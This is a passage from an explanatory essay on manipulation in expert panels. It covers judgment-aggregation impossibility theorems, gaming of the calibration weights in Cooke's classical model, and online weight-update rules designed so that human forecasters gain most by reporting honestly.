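Each economist's figures are consistent, but the medians are not, since 106 thousand times 26 million is 2,756 billion. The averages are also inconsistent, because they imply a GDP of 3,090 billion.

The panel could ignore the direct estimates of GDP and multiply the other two medians, which gives 2,756 billion. No economist can then lie to bring the panel's figure for output per worker, or for the number of workers, closer to her own, but GDP can still be manipulated. If Economist 1 reports 27.36 million workers instead of 25 million, her report becomes the median and GDP comes out at 2,900 billion, which is what she believes. Economist 2 can raise GDP to 3,016 billion by reporting output per worker of 116 thousand instead of 87 thousand, even though she already thinks the panel's figure for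 output per worker is too high.

Whoever designs the procedure can also influence the result. If the panel took the medians for GDP and the number of workers and derived output per worker from them, GDP would be 2,900 billion without anyone lying. Dietrich and List warn that in an interconnected system such as an economy or the climate, there may be no clear criterion for which variables should come first.

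### The three theorems of 2026

With several questions, Dietrich and List's definition of manipulation also covers a false report on one question that moves the group's answer on a different question towards the expert's own. A rule is *non-manipulable* if no expert ever has an opportunity for either kind of manipulation. This standard is strict because it counts Expert 2's lie about the site as manipulation, even though the lie also makes the town disagree with her on condition A.

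Theorem 1 shows that no rule can meet all six of the following requirements if some set of three or more answers is contradictory while every smaller selection from it is consistent. "The site is stable", "the budget is sufficient" and "don't build" form such a set. The rule must accept any consistent reports and always return a consistent result. It must treat the experts equally, and when they split into two camps, it must not favour one camp because of what it believes. It must settle each question using only the reports on that question, which is called *independence*. Finally, an answer it gives must not change when one more expert adopts that answer.

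The bridge example shows why. Suppose two experts affirm A, one denies it, and all three deny B. If the group sided with the lone expert on A, it would also have to side with a lone expert who affirmed A, because it must treat opposed views equally. Condition A would then pass with one supporter and fail with two, so gaining a supporter could defeat it. The group must therefore follow the majority on A and, by the same argument, on B. When everyone affirms A, the decision to build depends only on B, so the group must follow the majority on the bridge too. In the table, however, the three majorities contradict one another, so the group cannot follow them all.

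Theorem 2 gives a reason to require independence. If a rule accepts all consistent reports and is non-manipulable, it must satisfy independence, and its answer must not change when another expert adopts that answer. If the group's GDP figure moves when an expert keeps her own GDP figure but changes her other reports, one of the two results is better for her because it lies in the direction of her figure from the other. If her honest reports produce the worse result, she can lie to get the better one.

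The argument about adopting the group's answer is similar. If the group's answer changes when another expert adopts it, as a plain average does, then an expert who sincerely believes the original answer can restore it with a false report.

Theorem 3 combines the other two. When three or more questions are linked in this way, any rule can be manipulated if it accepts all consistent reports, returns consistent results, treats all experts equally, and treats opposed judgments equally.

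The median does work if anyone who gives a higher figure than a colleague on one question never gives a lower one on another. The same expert is then in the middle every time, and the group adopts her consistent set of figures. But a group can't count on its members to disagree in this way. Economist 2, for example, gives the lowest figure for output per worker and the highest for the number of workers.

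### Gibbard–Satterthwaite and yes/no judgments

By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if an election has at least three possible winners and voters can have any preferences, only a dictatorship is immune to manipulation. Allan Gibbard proved the theorem in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975.

The theorem does not carry over directly to expert panels. *Models of Manipulation on Aggregation of Binary Evaluations* (Dokow and Falik, 2012) points out that an expert's list of answers, unlike a voter's ranking of candidates, doesn't show which of two group results she prefers. Expert 2 can have the town agree with her about either the site or the bridge, but her answers don't show which matters more to her.

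Dietrich and List proved a counterpart for yes/no judgments in 2007, using their strict definition, which needs no assumption about preferences. Suppose chains of implication connect every question to every other, and the group's answer to each question can be yes or no, depending on the experts' reports. Then a rule that accepts all consistent reports and always gives complete, consistent answers is non-manipulable only if one expert dictates every answer.

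The proof again starts from independence. Any set of experts who can decide one question can also decide whatever follows from it, and therefore every question on the list. If two sets of experts both have this power, the experts who belong to both must have it too, or the group could contradict itself as it does in the bridge example. Repeating this step shrinks the set to a single expert.

### Do unequal weights escape the result?

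The 2026 theorem assumes that the rule treats experts equally, so it does not rule out credibility-based weighting. But ordinary weights don't solve the problem. If Expert 1 has a weight of 0.4 and the others have 0.3 each, each condition has 0.7 support and the bridge has only 0.4, so the contradiction remains.

Nehring and Puppe (2007), in *Consistent Judgement Aggregation*, worked out which rules are possible if experts need not be treated equally. They keep independence and require that extra support never count against an answer. When everyone accepts that the bridge needs both conditions and nothing more, the only consistent rules are *oligarchies*, in which the group affirms a condition or approves the bridge if and only if every member of a fixed set of experts does. The set can include everyone, which gives a unanimity rule, or just one expert, which gives a dictatorship.

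Such a rule cannot use graded credibility. Each expert either has a veto or has no influence, so a brilliant expert and a barely competent one count the same if both have vetoes. In the bridge example, requiring unanimity leads the town to reject both conditions and the bridge. These judgments are consistent and nobody can gain by lying, but the town officially rejects the claim that the site is stable even though two of its three experts believe it is.

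Small changes to the decision rule remove even this possibility. If the bridge needs a stable site and either a sufficient budget or a private sponsor, only dictatorship remains possible. The same is true if the experts also vote on whether the two conditions are the right test, because Dietrich and List's 2007 theorem then applies, and it does not assume that experts are treated equally.

Dietrich and List (2023), in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*, consider a panel that gives probabilities for several connected propositions, such as no flood, a minor flood and a major flood. They require the rule to adopt any view the experts all share. Non-manipulability implies independence, as before. Since the probabilities of separate outcomes must add up, an older theorem then leaves only the linear pool with fixed weights. But if an expert with a weight between 0 and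 1 changes her report to match the pool's figure, that figure changes. The only non-manipulable weights are therefore 1 for one expert and 0 for everyone else.

Taking the median does not help here. If each of three engineers is certain of a different one of the three outcomes, the median probability of each outcome is zero.

This is consistent with the threshold method of Laraki and Varloot, which takes medians of the chance that the river stays below each height, because their method protects only those chances from manipulation. Suppose three engineers put the chance of staying below three metres at 20, 40 and 60 per cent, and below four metres at 60, 50 and 90 per cent respectively. The medians are 40 and 60, so the group gives a 20 per cent chance to a peak between three and four metres. The first engineer believes that chance is 40 per cent. If she reports 80 instead of 60 for four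 metres, the group's figure becomes 40.

### What a group can keep if it asks for less

Experts can still be weighted by credibility if the group is willing to leave some questions open. Dietrich and List show that supermajority rules can be both consistent and non-manipulable if the threshold is high enough. When no contradiction needs more than three answers, the threshold is just over two-thirds, or seven votes out of nine. The reasoning also works for fixed weights. If three answers each have more than two-thirds of the weight behind them, the experts who reject at least one of the three hold less than the full weight, so at least one expert accepts all three. Since every expert is consistent, the three answers must be consistent too. The drawback is that the group will often have no answer, even when it needs one, as when a town must decide whether to build a bridge.

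A looser link between findings and decision also helps. In *Justifiable Group Choice*, Nehring and Puppe (2007) describe an editor who asks three referees whether a paper is correct, whether it is original and whether to publish it. Incorrect papers must be rejected and papers that are both correct and original must be accepted, but a correct, unoriginal paper can go either way. The editor can follow the majority on correctness and on publication if she treats the paper as original only when all three referees do. This is the only rule of its kind that treats the referees equally, but it gives each of them a veto on originality.

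The other option is to tolerate some lies. Dokow and Falik study rules that prevent a lie only when it would bring the group's answer to some question into line with the expert's own view without moving any other answer away from that view. Such rules exist for every set of linked questions. One rule takes a majority vote on each question and, if the results conflict, chooses the consistent set of answers that differs least from them, breaking ties in a fixed order. Their proof also covers majority votes that give experts fixed, unequal weights.

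This is the most useful of the positive results for a group that wants to weight its experts, but it offers little protection against outcome-motivated experts. Expert 2 gladly gives up the town's agreement about the site to stop the bridge, yet her lie doesn't count as manipulation under this weaker standard because she loses something by telling it.

### Will experts use the opportunity?

In response to their own theorems, Dietrich and List argue that experts may lack the information or the desire to exploit an opportunity to manipulate the result, or may fail to work out which lie would succeed. They add that lying can damage an expert's reputation, especially if her colleagues have already heard her view in a panel discussion.

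*An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) goes further and suggests that manipulation is of little interest when experts only contribute opinions and the group's judgment doesn't affect them. That would cover many scientific panels, but experts can care about a decision that doesn't affect them, and some are affected. Dietrich and List imagine an oil company owner who accepts that carbon dioxide emissions cause global warming but wants the panel to deny it, because its finding will determine her taxes. Even a non-manipulable rule gives her no reason to be honest, since she wants to move the group away from her own belief.

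The need to know other experts' views protects a group against some lies more than others. Economist 1 had to know her colleagues' figures to settle on 27.36 million workers, and nobody in the Karlsruhe budget experiment managed that kind of calculation. But if Expert 2 only wants to stop the bridge, she can deny both conditions without knowing anything about the other experts' views.

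## Does scoring experts on questions with known answers keep them honest?

In the rules discussed so far, the experts' weights are given. Organisers can also base each expert's weight on her answers to *calibration questions*, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. Scoring her against the true answers seems to give her a reason to say what she believes.

The best-known method of this kind is the *classical model* of Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology. Organisations use it when data can't settle a question, such as how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) lists the British government, the European Commission and the US Environmental Protection Agency among those that have commissioned studies using it.

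### How the classical model sets weights

For each question, an expert gives her 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile, which are the values she thinks the true answer has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of lying below. These figures divide the possible values into four intervals with probabilities of 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent.

The organisers usually ask about ten calibration questions from the experts' own field, and score the answers in two ways.

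*Statistical accuracy* measures how well the expert's probabilities fit the true answers as a set. If *N* is the number of questions, *s*ᵢ the share of true answers that fell in interval *i*, and *p*ᵢ the probability she gave that interval, the organisers calculate

2*N* Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ).

The mismatch is zero if the shares match her probabilities exactly, and it grows as they diverge. Her accuracy score is a p-value, the probability of a mismatch at least this large if her percentiles were right. The organisers calculate it from the chi-square distribution. A score near zero means her probabilities are hard to reconcile with the known answers.

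*Informativeness* measures how concentrated her probabilities are. If *r*ᵢ is the share of the whole range of possible values that interval *i* covers, her score on a question is

Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ),

and the organisers average it over the questions. Narrower ranges score higher, whether or not they contain the truth.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of her two scores, or zero if her accuracy falls below a cut-off. The group's forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

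Suppose three engineers answer ten questions about percentages. They all give a median of 50 for every question and differ only in how sure they are. The cut-off is 0.05.

| Engineer | Percentiles given | True answers per interval | Accuracy | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30, 50, 70 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.456 | 80% |
| B | 40, 50, 60 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.116 | 20% |
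| C | 45, 50, 55 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0 |

C's ranges are a quarter as wide as A's, which makes her about three times as informative. But six of the ten true answers fell outside C's ranges, and A's accuracy score is more than 400 times hers. Even without the cut-off, C would get less than 1 per cent of the weight.

Experts on real panels also differ far more in accuracy than in informativeness. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, reports that informativeness typically varies by a factor of less than three within a panel, and accuracy by several orders of magnitude. Overconfidence like C's is common. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, report that 73 per cent of 322 experts in studies from before 2006 had accuracy scores below 0.05.

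### What the scoring rule promises

Cooke considered manipulation when he designed the weights. He objects to choosing whatever weights give the group the best score on the calibration questions, because such weights often don't reflect how well each expert did and could tempt experts to "game the system" by slanting their answers towards the result they want.

He therefore requires the product of the two scores to be *asymptotically strictly proper*. This means that, as the number of calibration questions grows, an expert maximises her expected score if and only if she states percentiles that match her true beliefs. The proof assumes that she regards the questions as independent, and it requires a cut-off strictly between 0 and 1.

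One reason for the cut-off is that informativeness has no upper limit, while the accuracy score never reaches zero on a finite set of questions. Without a cut-off, an expert could in principle raise the product of the two scores as high as she liked by making her ranges absurdly narrow. The cut-off means that an expert who did this would almost certainly get zero weight.

The claim that scoring keeps experts honest applies only to their average probabilities over the whole set of questions. The weights do not give experts an incentive to report honestly on each separate question, an issue Clemen (2008) raised in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*.

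An engineer could earn the highest possible accuracy score on ten questions while knowing only that each answer is a percentage between 3 and 97. On four questions she gives 1, 98 and 99 as her 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile, so the truth must fall between the first two. On another four she gives 1, 2 and 99, so it must fall between the last two. On the remaining two she gives 1, 2 and 3, then 97, 98 and 99, so the truth falls above her range once and below it once. Whatever the true answers are, her counts are 1, 4, 4 and 1, which earns an accuracy score of 0.83. Her informativeness is 1.89, because most of her answers put nearly half the probability in a tiny interval. The product of the two scores is more than three times Engineer A's.

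An expert could still exploit this loophole if there were more questions. With 20, she could match the required frequencies exactly and score a perfect 1, which an honest expert would rarely do. A person reading her answers would catch her, because organisers of these studies record experts' reasons as well as their figures, and nobody could give a sensible reason for 1, 98 and 99. An expert who shifted only a few medians to balance her hits would be harder to catch.

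Under an ordinary proper scoring rule, applied to each question separately, such answers would lower an expert's expected score. Nane and Cooke (2024) explain in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* that the classical model does not use one because, in their view, rewarding honesty is not the same as rewarding quality. If an expert gives heads a 50 per cent chance on each of 100 coin tosses, her total quadratic score is the same whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, although 100 heads would show that she was badly wrong about the coin.

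In the other example, two forecasters each give the probability of rain for 1,000 days, using ten probabilities from 5 to 95 per cent on 100 days each. For the first, it rains on exactly 5 per cent of the "5 per cent" days, 15 per cent of the "15 per cent" days, and so on. For the second, it rains on 1 per cent of the days in each group below 50 per cent and on 99 per cent of the days in each group above. The second forecaster's stated probabilities are badly off, yet her average penalty is 0.18, compared with 0.34 for the first.

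Nane and Cooke consider this a defect in the quadratic score, but whether it is one depends on how the forecasts are used. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50 per cent would choose wrongly on 1 day in 100 with the second forecaster and on 25 days in 100 with the first. A dam operator who needs the probabilities to be right would prefer the first forecaster. Cooke chose to reward accurate probabilities, and so gave up the protection against dishonesty on single questions.

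### Ten questions instead of infinitely many

Even an expert who ignores that loophole can gain from some dishonesty when there are few questions. Suppose an engineer's honest values for the three percentiles are 10, 50 and 90 on each of ten questions, and she spreads her belief evenly within each interval. If she reports 20, 50 and 80 instead, her expected accuracy score falls from about 0.44 to 0.21, but her informativeness rises sixfold, from 0.04 to 0.23, so the expected product of the two nearly triples. With a hundred questions, the same lie would leave her with an accuracy score close to zero.

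That example is extreme, since no expert in Hanea and Nane's data had an informativeness score below 0.25. The gain from overstating confidence shrinks quickly as an expert's honest range gets narrower. An engineer who believes 20, 50 and 80 can raise her expected product by about 13 per cent, and one who believes 30, 50 and 70 by less than 1 per cent. The incentive to overstate confidence is therefore small for most experts, but it is strongest for those who know least.

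Luck is a larger problem with ten questions. Hanea and Nane compare two experts whose answers differed only in four medians. The expert who happened to get those four exactly right scored 0.39 and the other scored 0.83, because a true value equal to the median counts as falling below it. They warn against reading much into such differences, but the weights are proportional to the scores. They recommend at least 15 calibration questions where time allows.

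The assumption of independence can also fail. If the calibration questions cover next spring's peak level on ten nearby rivers, an engineer may expect the peaks to be all high or all low, depending on the rain. Her honest medians would probably all miss in the same direction and earn a very poor score. She could protect herself by setting five medians too high and five too low.

### Relative weights and movable cut-offs

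The proof concerns an expert's own score, but her influence depends on her share of the total score. Other experts' answers also affect her score directly. The range used to measure informativeness normally extends slightly beyond the most extreme figure anyone gave, so one expert's wild guess makes the others look more informative and narrows the differences between them.

The proof does not determine where the cut-off should be. In the most common version, the organisers try different cut-offs after seeing the answers and keep the one that gives the group's combined forecast the best score. Cooke says this typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

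*Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* gives the scores of all 11 experts in a study of whether Asian carp could establish themselves in Lake Erie. Expert 4, who had an accuracy score of 0.76, received all the weight. Expert 9 had an accuracy score of 0.53 and received none, although the product of their accuracy and information scores was slightly higher than Expert 4's (0.68 against 0.65).

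For experts who want influence, this is close to a winner-take-all contest. Witkowski et al. (2021) point out in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that such contests can lead forecasters to take big risks instead of reporting their beliefs. Cooke and his colleagues treat the optimised cut-off as compatible with the incentive claim, but the proof assumes a fixed cut-off, and the optimised one depends on everyone's answers.

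Other organisers dislike giving experts zero weight, so they set the cut-off low enough that every expert gets some. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, concedes that this is "not really consistent with the scoring rule philosophy", though he adds that it has worked well in practice. Nane and Cooke say that weights without a cut-off do not meet the requirement for a proper score.

### The real question has no answer key

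The largest weakness in the incentive is that organisers don't score experts' answers to the real questions. A group consults experts about quantities it can't observe, and Colson and Cooke note that the true values rarely become available afterwards. When the organisers apply the weights, experts therefore risk only their reputations by answering the real question dishonestly.

Many studies use *item weights*, which combine an expert's accuracy on the calibration questions with her informativeness on the question at hand, so her answer to the real question affects her weight on it. The idea is that experts will give narrow ranges where they know a lot and wide ones where they don't. But if Engineer A gives 45, 50 and 55 on the real question instead of her honest 30, 50 and 70, her informativeness on it rises from 0.55 to 1.76. If B answers as before, A's weight on that question goes from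 80 to 93 per cent. Her accuracy score stays at 0.83, because her range on the real question is never checked against a true answer. An expert can therefore gain influence by answering the calibration questions honestly and exaggerating her certainty on the rest.

An expert who wants a particular outcome can use a simpler strategy. She can earn a high weight honestly and then lie on the question she cares about. Suppose all three engineers believe the river has a 20 per cent chance of topping the levee, and the council will reinforce it if the combined estimate is above 30 per cent. A wants the work done. If her record has earned her 80 per cent of the weight, she can get it by reporting 33 per cent. With equal weights she would have to report more than 50 per cent, which her colleagues would be more likely to question.

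Organisers can make it harder for experts to answer the calibration questions honestly and lie on the real ones by mixing the two together. If an expert can't tell which answers will be scored, any false answer puts her weight at risk. Hanea and Nane expect experts to recognise some calibration questions about the past, while questions about the near future may be harder to spot. But an engineer who wants to argue for a stronger levee will still recognise the question about the levee, however the questions are mixed.

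Such stakes are ordinary. On the carp panel, for example, two of the 11 members worked for an association of commercial fishers, whose livelihoods the carp could affect. Nothing suggests that either of them misreported, but if they had, and only on the questions about the future of carp in Lake Erie, their scores would not have revealed it.

### Do the weights make forecasts more accurate?

Cooke and others have tested the classical model's accuracy on dozens of real panels. The experts on these panels were presumably sincere, so the tests do not measure resistance to manipulation. They do show whether a group that accepts the risks of unequal weights gains any accuracy.

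Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies carried out between 2006 and 2015. When both methods were tested on the calibration questions used to set the weights, performance weights had the higher product of accuracy and informativeness in 32 of the 33. That test favours performance weights because they were fitted to the same questions. The answers to the studies' main questions were seldom available, so Colson and Cooke then set the weights on 80 per cent of the calibration questions and tested the forecasts on the rest, averaging over every possible split. Performance weights scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least that favourable would be about 0.001.

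The advantage of performance weighting was much smaller on the unseen questions. The product of the accuracy and informativeness scores was on average 3.4 times as high as with equal weights in the first test and 1.4 times as high in the second. On unseen questions, performance-weighted forecasts had only about three-quarters of the statistical accuracy score of equally weighted ones, but their product was still higher because they were roughly twice as informative. Colson and Cooke call the loss of accuracy an "out-of-sample penalty" and consider it minor, given how widely accuracy scores vary between experts, though it might matter more to a group that mainly fears being overconfident.

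Performance weights also seem to improve the central estimate. Colson and Cooke cite an earlier analysis in which Eggstaff and colleagues made 75 million predictions of this kind from older studies. The performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted median in 74 per cent of them.

Other tests gave weaker results. Clemen removed one calibration question at a time, used the others to predict it, and found that performance weights did better in only 9 of 14 studies. Cooke split the questions of 13 larger studies in half, used each half to predict the other, and found that performance weights did better in 20 of 26 comparisons. In 2009, Lin and Cheng also removed questions one at a time and found no significant difference across 40 studies.

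Cooke has a good argument that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80 per cent chance of heads and another gives it 20 per cent. After equal numbers of heads and tails, weights based on how well each expert's probabilities fit the tosses are equal, and the combined chance of heads is 50 per cent. If one tail is removed, the expert who expected heads gets four times the other's weight, and the combined chance of the missing tail falls to 32 per cent. Removing a head has the reverse effect, so each removal shifts weight towards the expert who was wrong about the removed toss.

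Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, extended the comparison to 49 studies. This strengthened the case for performance weights, and Cooke puts the probability of the out-of-sample result at about two in ten million if the methods were equally good. Cooke and colleagues also tested whether differences between experts were just noise by shuffling each panel's answers at random among its members. Nane and Cooke report that in 38 of the 49 studies, accuracy scores varied more in the real panel than in the typical shuffled one. Some experts really are better than others at stating their uncertainty, but that justifies unequal weights only if the group can estimate the weights well.

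In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, Bolger and Rowe (2015) argued that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits because valid and reliable measures of expertise are so hard to construct. In a reply with the same title (2015), Cooke complained that the extensive public data on expert performance had "played no role in their evaluation". Bolger and Rowe called for experimental evidence in the subtitle of their response, *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015).

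Cooke has the stronger argument about whether skill carries over from some calibration questions to others, since the split-question tests measure this directly. Those tests cannot show that skill carries over to the real questions, which may concern the distant future or unprecedented events. Hanea and Nane, who are sympathetic to the classical model, call this second kind of carryover one of the model's main assumptions. They also cite two studies in which experts who were good at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another.

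## Can weights updated after every forecast reward honesty?

Cooke's classical model scores experts on one batch of calibration questions and then uses their answers to questions that nobody will score. A weather service or polling website learns the outcome soon after each forecast, so it can score every forecast and adjust the weights before the next one. But some ways of adjusting the weights still reward lying, even if every expert cares only about gaining influence and not about what the group predicts.

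### Misreporting to gain weight

In *Optimal Reporting of Predictions*, Bayarri and DeGroot (1989) studied a decision maker who gives each expert a starting weight and updates it once the outcome is known. The standard Bayesian update multiplies each expert's weight by the probability she gave to what happened, then divides by the total so the weights again sum to one.

Suppose two forecasters have equal weights. One believes the chance of rain is 70 per cent and knows that her rival will report 10 per cent. If she reports *p*, her expected weight is

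0.7 × *p*/(*p* + 0.1) + 0.3 × (1 − *p*)/(1.9 − *p*).

This is highest when *p* is about 0.575. An honest report would give her 87.5 per cent of the weight if it rains and 25 per cent if it doesn't. Reporting 57.5 per cent gives her 85.2 and 32.1 per cent. She has little more to gain if it rains, because she will already be far ahead of her rival, so she gives up some weight in that case to keep more if it stays dry.

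The lie raises her expected weight only from 68.8 to 69.3 per cent, but it harms the group more by lowering the linear pool from 40 to about 34 per cent.

Bayarri and DeGroot also identified the only utility functions for weight that make honesty always an expert's best policy. One is the logarithm of the ratio of her weight to everyone else's combined weight. The update multiplies this ratio by the probability she gave to the outcome and divides it by a figure she can't influence, so her utility rises and falls with the logarithm of that probability, which is a proper score. But organisers can't choose what their experts value, and few people would regard losing all their weight as infinitely bad, as this function implies.

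Experts face a similar temptation when an audience judges how well informed they are without using a formula. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, find that such an expert typically does not want to reveal what she has observed. Suppose everyone knows that 90 per cent of days are dry, and a forecaster has private evidence, right three times in four, that points to rain today. The chance of a dry day is still 75 per cent, so if she wants her evidence to look accurate, she should claim that it pointed to a dry day. An audience that understands this learns nothing from her claim. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that in equilibrium such experts can credibly communicate only part of their information.

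Unlike such an audience, organisers who commit to a formula in advance can look for one that rewards honesty.

### The weighted majority algorithm

Computer scientists developed several of these formulas on the assumption that experts are honest. In the *weighted majority algorithm*, every expert starts with a weight of 1. After each event, the organisers multiply her weight by

1 − η × loss.

Her *loss* is a penalty between 0 and 1 for that forecast. The *learning rate*, η, is a number below one half that controls how quickly weights change. The group predicts whichever outcome has more weight behind it. In a randomised version, it predicts each outcome with a probability equal to that outcome's share of the weight.

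The usual measure of success is *regret*, the group's total loss minus that of the single expert who did best in hindsight. With honest experts, the randomised version has *vanishing regret*, meaning its regret per forecast approaches zero as forecasts accumulate, whatever the outcomes. The version that always follows the majority guarantees only a loss of at most about twice the best expert's.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers asked what happens to these guarantees when each expert reports whatever maximises her expected weight. Suppose the loss is the distance between the report and the outcome, known as *absolute loss*. An expert with belief *b* who reports *p* expects the organisers to multiply her weight by

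1 − η × [*b* + (1 − 2*b*)*p*].

This is highest at *p* = 0 if *b* is below one half and at *p* = 1 if *b* is above it, so the expert who believes 49 per cent reports zero. If her only colleague is certain that the event will happen, their beliefs average 74.5 per cent, but the group sees reports of 0 and 1 and has to break a tie. FiveThirtyEight was rating pollsters mainly by absolute loss when Roughgarden and Schrijvers wrote.

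In the worst case, this rounding doubles the group's loss relative to the better expert's. Suppose that on every event one expert reports 0 and the other reports 1, and the group always picks the wrong one. Each time, the expert who was right was certain, while the one who was wrong privately put the probability at almost exactly one half. After *T* events the group's loss is *T*. Judged by their private beliefs, the two experts' combined loss is about *T*/2, so the better expert's loss is at most about *T*/4. The group's loss is then about four times hers, compared with a limit of about twice when experts are honest.

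Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that an update of this kind makes honesty optimal exactly when the weight's multiplier is a proper scoring rule. The quadratic score is one such rule, so if the organisers multiply an expert's weight by 1 − η(*p* − *r*)², she maximises her expected weight by reporting her belief. Here *p* is her forecast, *r* is the outcome and η is a positive constant.

### When the group cares about absolute loss

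A group can update weights with a proper score and still judge its own predictions by absolute loss. Roughgarden and Schrijvers give two such rules. One follows the weighted majority and updates weights with the *spherical score*, which is the probability *p* an expert gave to the actual outcome, divided by √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²). In the long run, its loss is at most 2 + √2, or about 3.41, times the best expert's. The other uses the quadratic score and randomises its prediction, unless the pooled forecast is within 0.382 of 0 or 1, in which case it predicts the nearer outcome. Its loss is at most 2.62 times the best expert's.

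Neither comes close to vanishing regret. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that no rule of this general type can achieve it under absolute loss, because a strictly proper score must penalise caution less than absolute loss does. An expert who always says 50 per cent has the same average absolute loss, 0.5 per forecast, as one who is always certain and right half the time. Under the quadratic score, the cautious expert loses only 0.25 per forecast, so she builds up more weight than her absolute loss justifies. If she then becomes certain and wrong, the group will follow her for too long.

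The impossibility result also covers many rules under which experts lie. It applies whenever an expert's best report never jumps after a small change in her belief, or sometimes fails to rise when her belief rises. Roughgarden and Schrijvers had to prove this directly. The group's prediction and the weights both depend on the reports, so asking for honest beliefs and having the organisers work out each expert's best lie for her would change both.

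The worst case may be rare. In their simulation, ten experts switched at random between periods of good and bad information, and the organisers used randomised rules. After 10,000 forecasts, losses were about 2 per cent above the best expert's under the proper scores, and 15 to 20 per cent above under the standard rule with experts who rounded their reports to 0 or 1. After 200,000 forecasts, the figures were about 0.3 and 14 per cent. The choice of proper score made little difference.

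### Why shares bring lying back

The honesty result for the quadratic score assumes that experts care about their weight before the organisers divide it by the total. Freeman and colleagues think this undivided weight is the wrong quantity, since doubling every expert's weight leaves each with the same influence. If experts care about their share of the total weight, the standard update rewards lying even with a proper score.

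In their example, described earlier, an expert believes the probability is 50 per cent while all her rivals report zero. With three equally weighted experts and η at 0.5, she does best by reporting about 53 per cent.

This lie moves her report away from her rivals' reports, whereas the forecaster in the Bayesian case shaded towards her rivals. Organisers can't correct for shading with a simple adjustment, because its direction depends on the rule and on what the other experts report.

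### A repair borrowed from betting

Freeman and colleagues repaired the rule with an idea from *wagering mechanisms*, in which people stake money on their forecasts and the organiser shares out the pot. In a scheme that Nicolas Lambert and colleagues proposed in 2008, someone who stakes *w* receives

*w* × (1 − her loss + the average loss),

where the average weights each person's loss by her stake and the stakes sum to one. She makes a profit if her loss is below the average. The payouts always add up to the stakes, so the organiser neither gains nor loses.

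Freeman and colleagues treat an expert's current weight as her money and her payout as her next weight. If she had to stake everything, one bad forecast could leave her with almost nothing, and a good expert might take a long time to recover. They therefore let her stake only a fraction η of her weight. She keeps (1 − η)*w* and receives η*w* × (1 − loss + average loss) on the rest, which adds up to

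new weight = old weight × [1 − η × (own loss − weighted average loss)].

The new weights already sum to one, so the organisers never have to divide by the total.

The average includes the expert's own loss, so she can influence it, but not enough to gain by lying. If her weight is *w*, each extra unit of loss lowers her next weight by η*w* directly and raises it by η*w*² through the average. That is a net fall of η*w*(1 − *w*), whatever her rivals report and whatever the outcome. She therefore maximises her expected weight by minimising her expected loss, and under a proper score she does that by reporting her belief.

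The table shows one round with the quadratic score and η set at 0.5.

| Forecaster | Old weight | Reported chance of rain | New weight if it rains | New weight if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 80% | 0.5475 | 0.4475 |
| B | 0.30 | 60% | 0.3105 | 0.3105 |
| C | 0.20 | 10% | 0.1420 | 0.2420 |

If it rains, the three losses are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.81, and their weighted average is 0.23. Forecaster A beats the average by 0.19, so her weight grows by half of that, or 9.5 per cent. If C believes the chance of rain is 10 per cent and reports it, her expected weight is 0.232. If she moves towards the others and reports 30 per cent, it is 0.229.

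### What honesty costs in accuracy

The repaired rule also has vanishing regret. With *K* experts and *T* forecasts, the best expert starts with a weight of 1/*K*, and her weight can never exceed 1. Each time she beats the weighted average, her weight grows, so she can't beat it by much for long without breaking that limit. Taking logarithms turns this into a bound on the group's regret:

regret ≤ (ln *K*)/η + η*T*.

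A small η makes the group slow to recognise the best expert, while a large one makes it overreact to luck. Setting η to √(ln *K*/*T*) balances the two terms and gives a regret of at most 2√(*T* ln *K*). The same bound holds if the group follows one expert chosen at random according to the weights, or if it uses the linear pool and the loss function is convex, as the quadratic loss is.

For general loss functions, no rule can improve on this rate of growth, even if its experts are honest. For the quadratic loss, however, a rule called Hedge, which multiplies each weight by e^(−η × loss), can keep total regret below a limit that doesn't grow with the number of forecasts. Hedge does not make honesty optimal, and Freeman and colleagues left open whether a rule that does could match it.

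The bound is also weak over short periods. With ten experts, it allows an average regret of about 0.01 per forecast over 100,000 forecasts, but 0.19 over the 267 games of an American football season. That is large, because always forecasting 50 per cent gives a quadratic loss of only 0.25.

Freeman and colleagues therefore tried their rule on real forecasts from a football prediction game run by FiveThirtyEight. More than 15,000 people took part in each of two seasons; 302 forecast every game in one season and 375 did in the other. They drew groups from these players at random and compared the rules. Their rule had almost the same regret as the standard multiplicative update, and Hedge had less regret than both.

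This test shows that the honest rule loses little accuracy when it receives the same reports as the standard one. It can't show whether the rule makes people more honest, because the players had already submitted their forecasts. The game also had a public leaderboard, and some players may have misreported their beliefs to climb it.

### Contests with a prize at the end

A leaderboard or a prize makes an expert's final rank matter more than her weight in the next round. In *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts*, Sadeghi and Fazel (2023) warn that pollsters may report more extreme beliefs to improve their public ratings. They also mention a 2023 contest, held on the data-science site Kaggle, that paid the top eight forecasters of a college basketball tournament.

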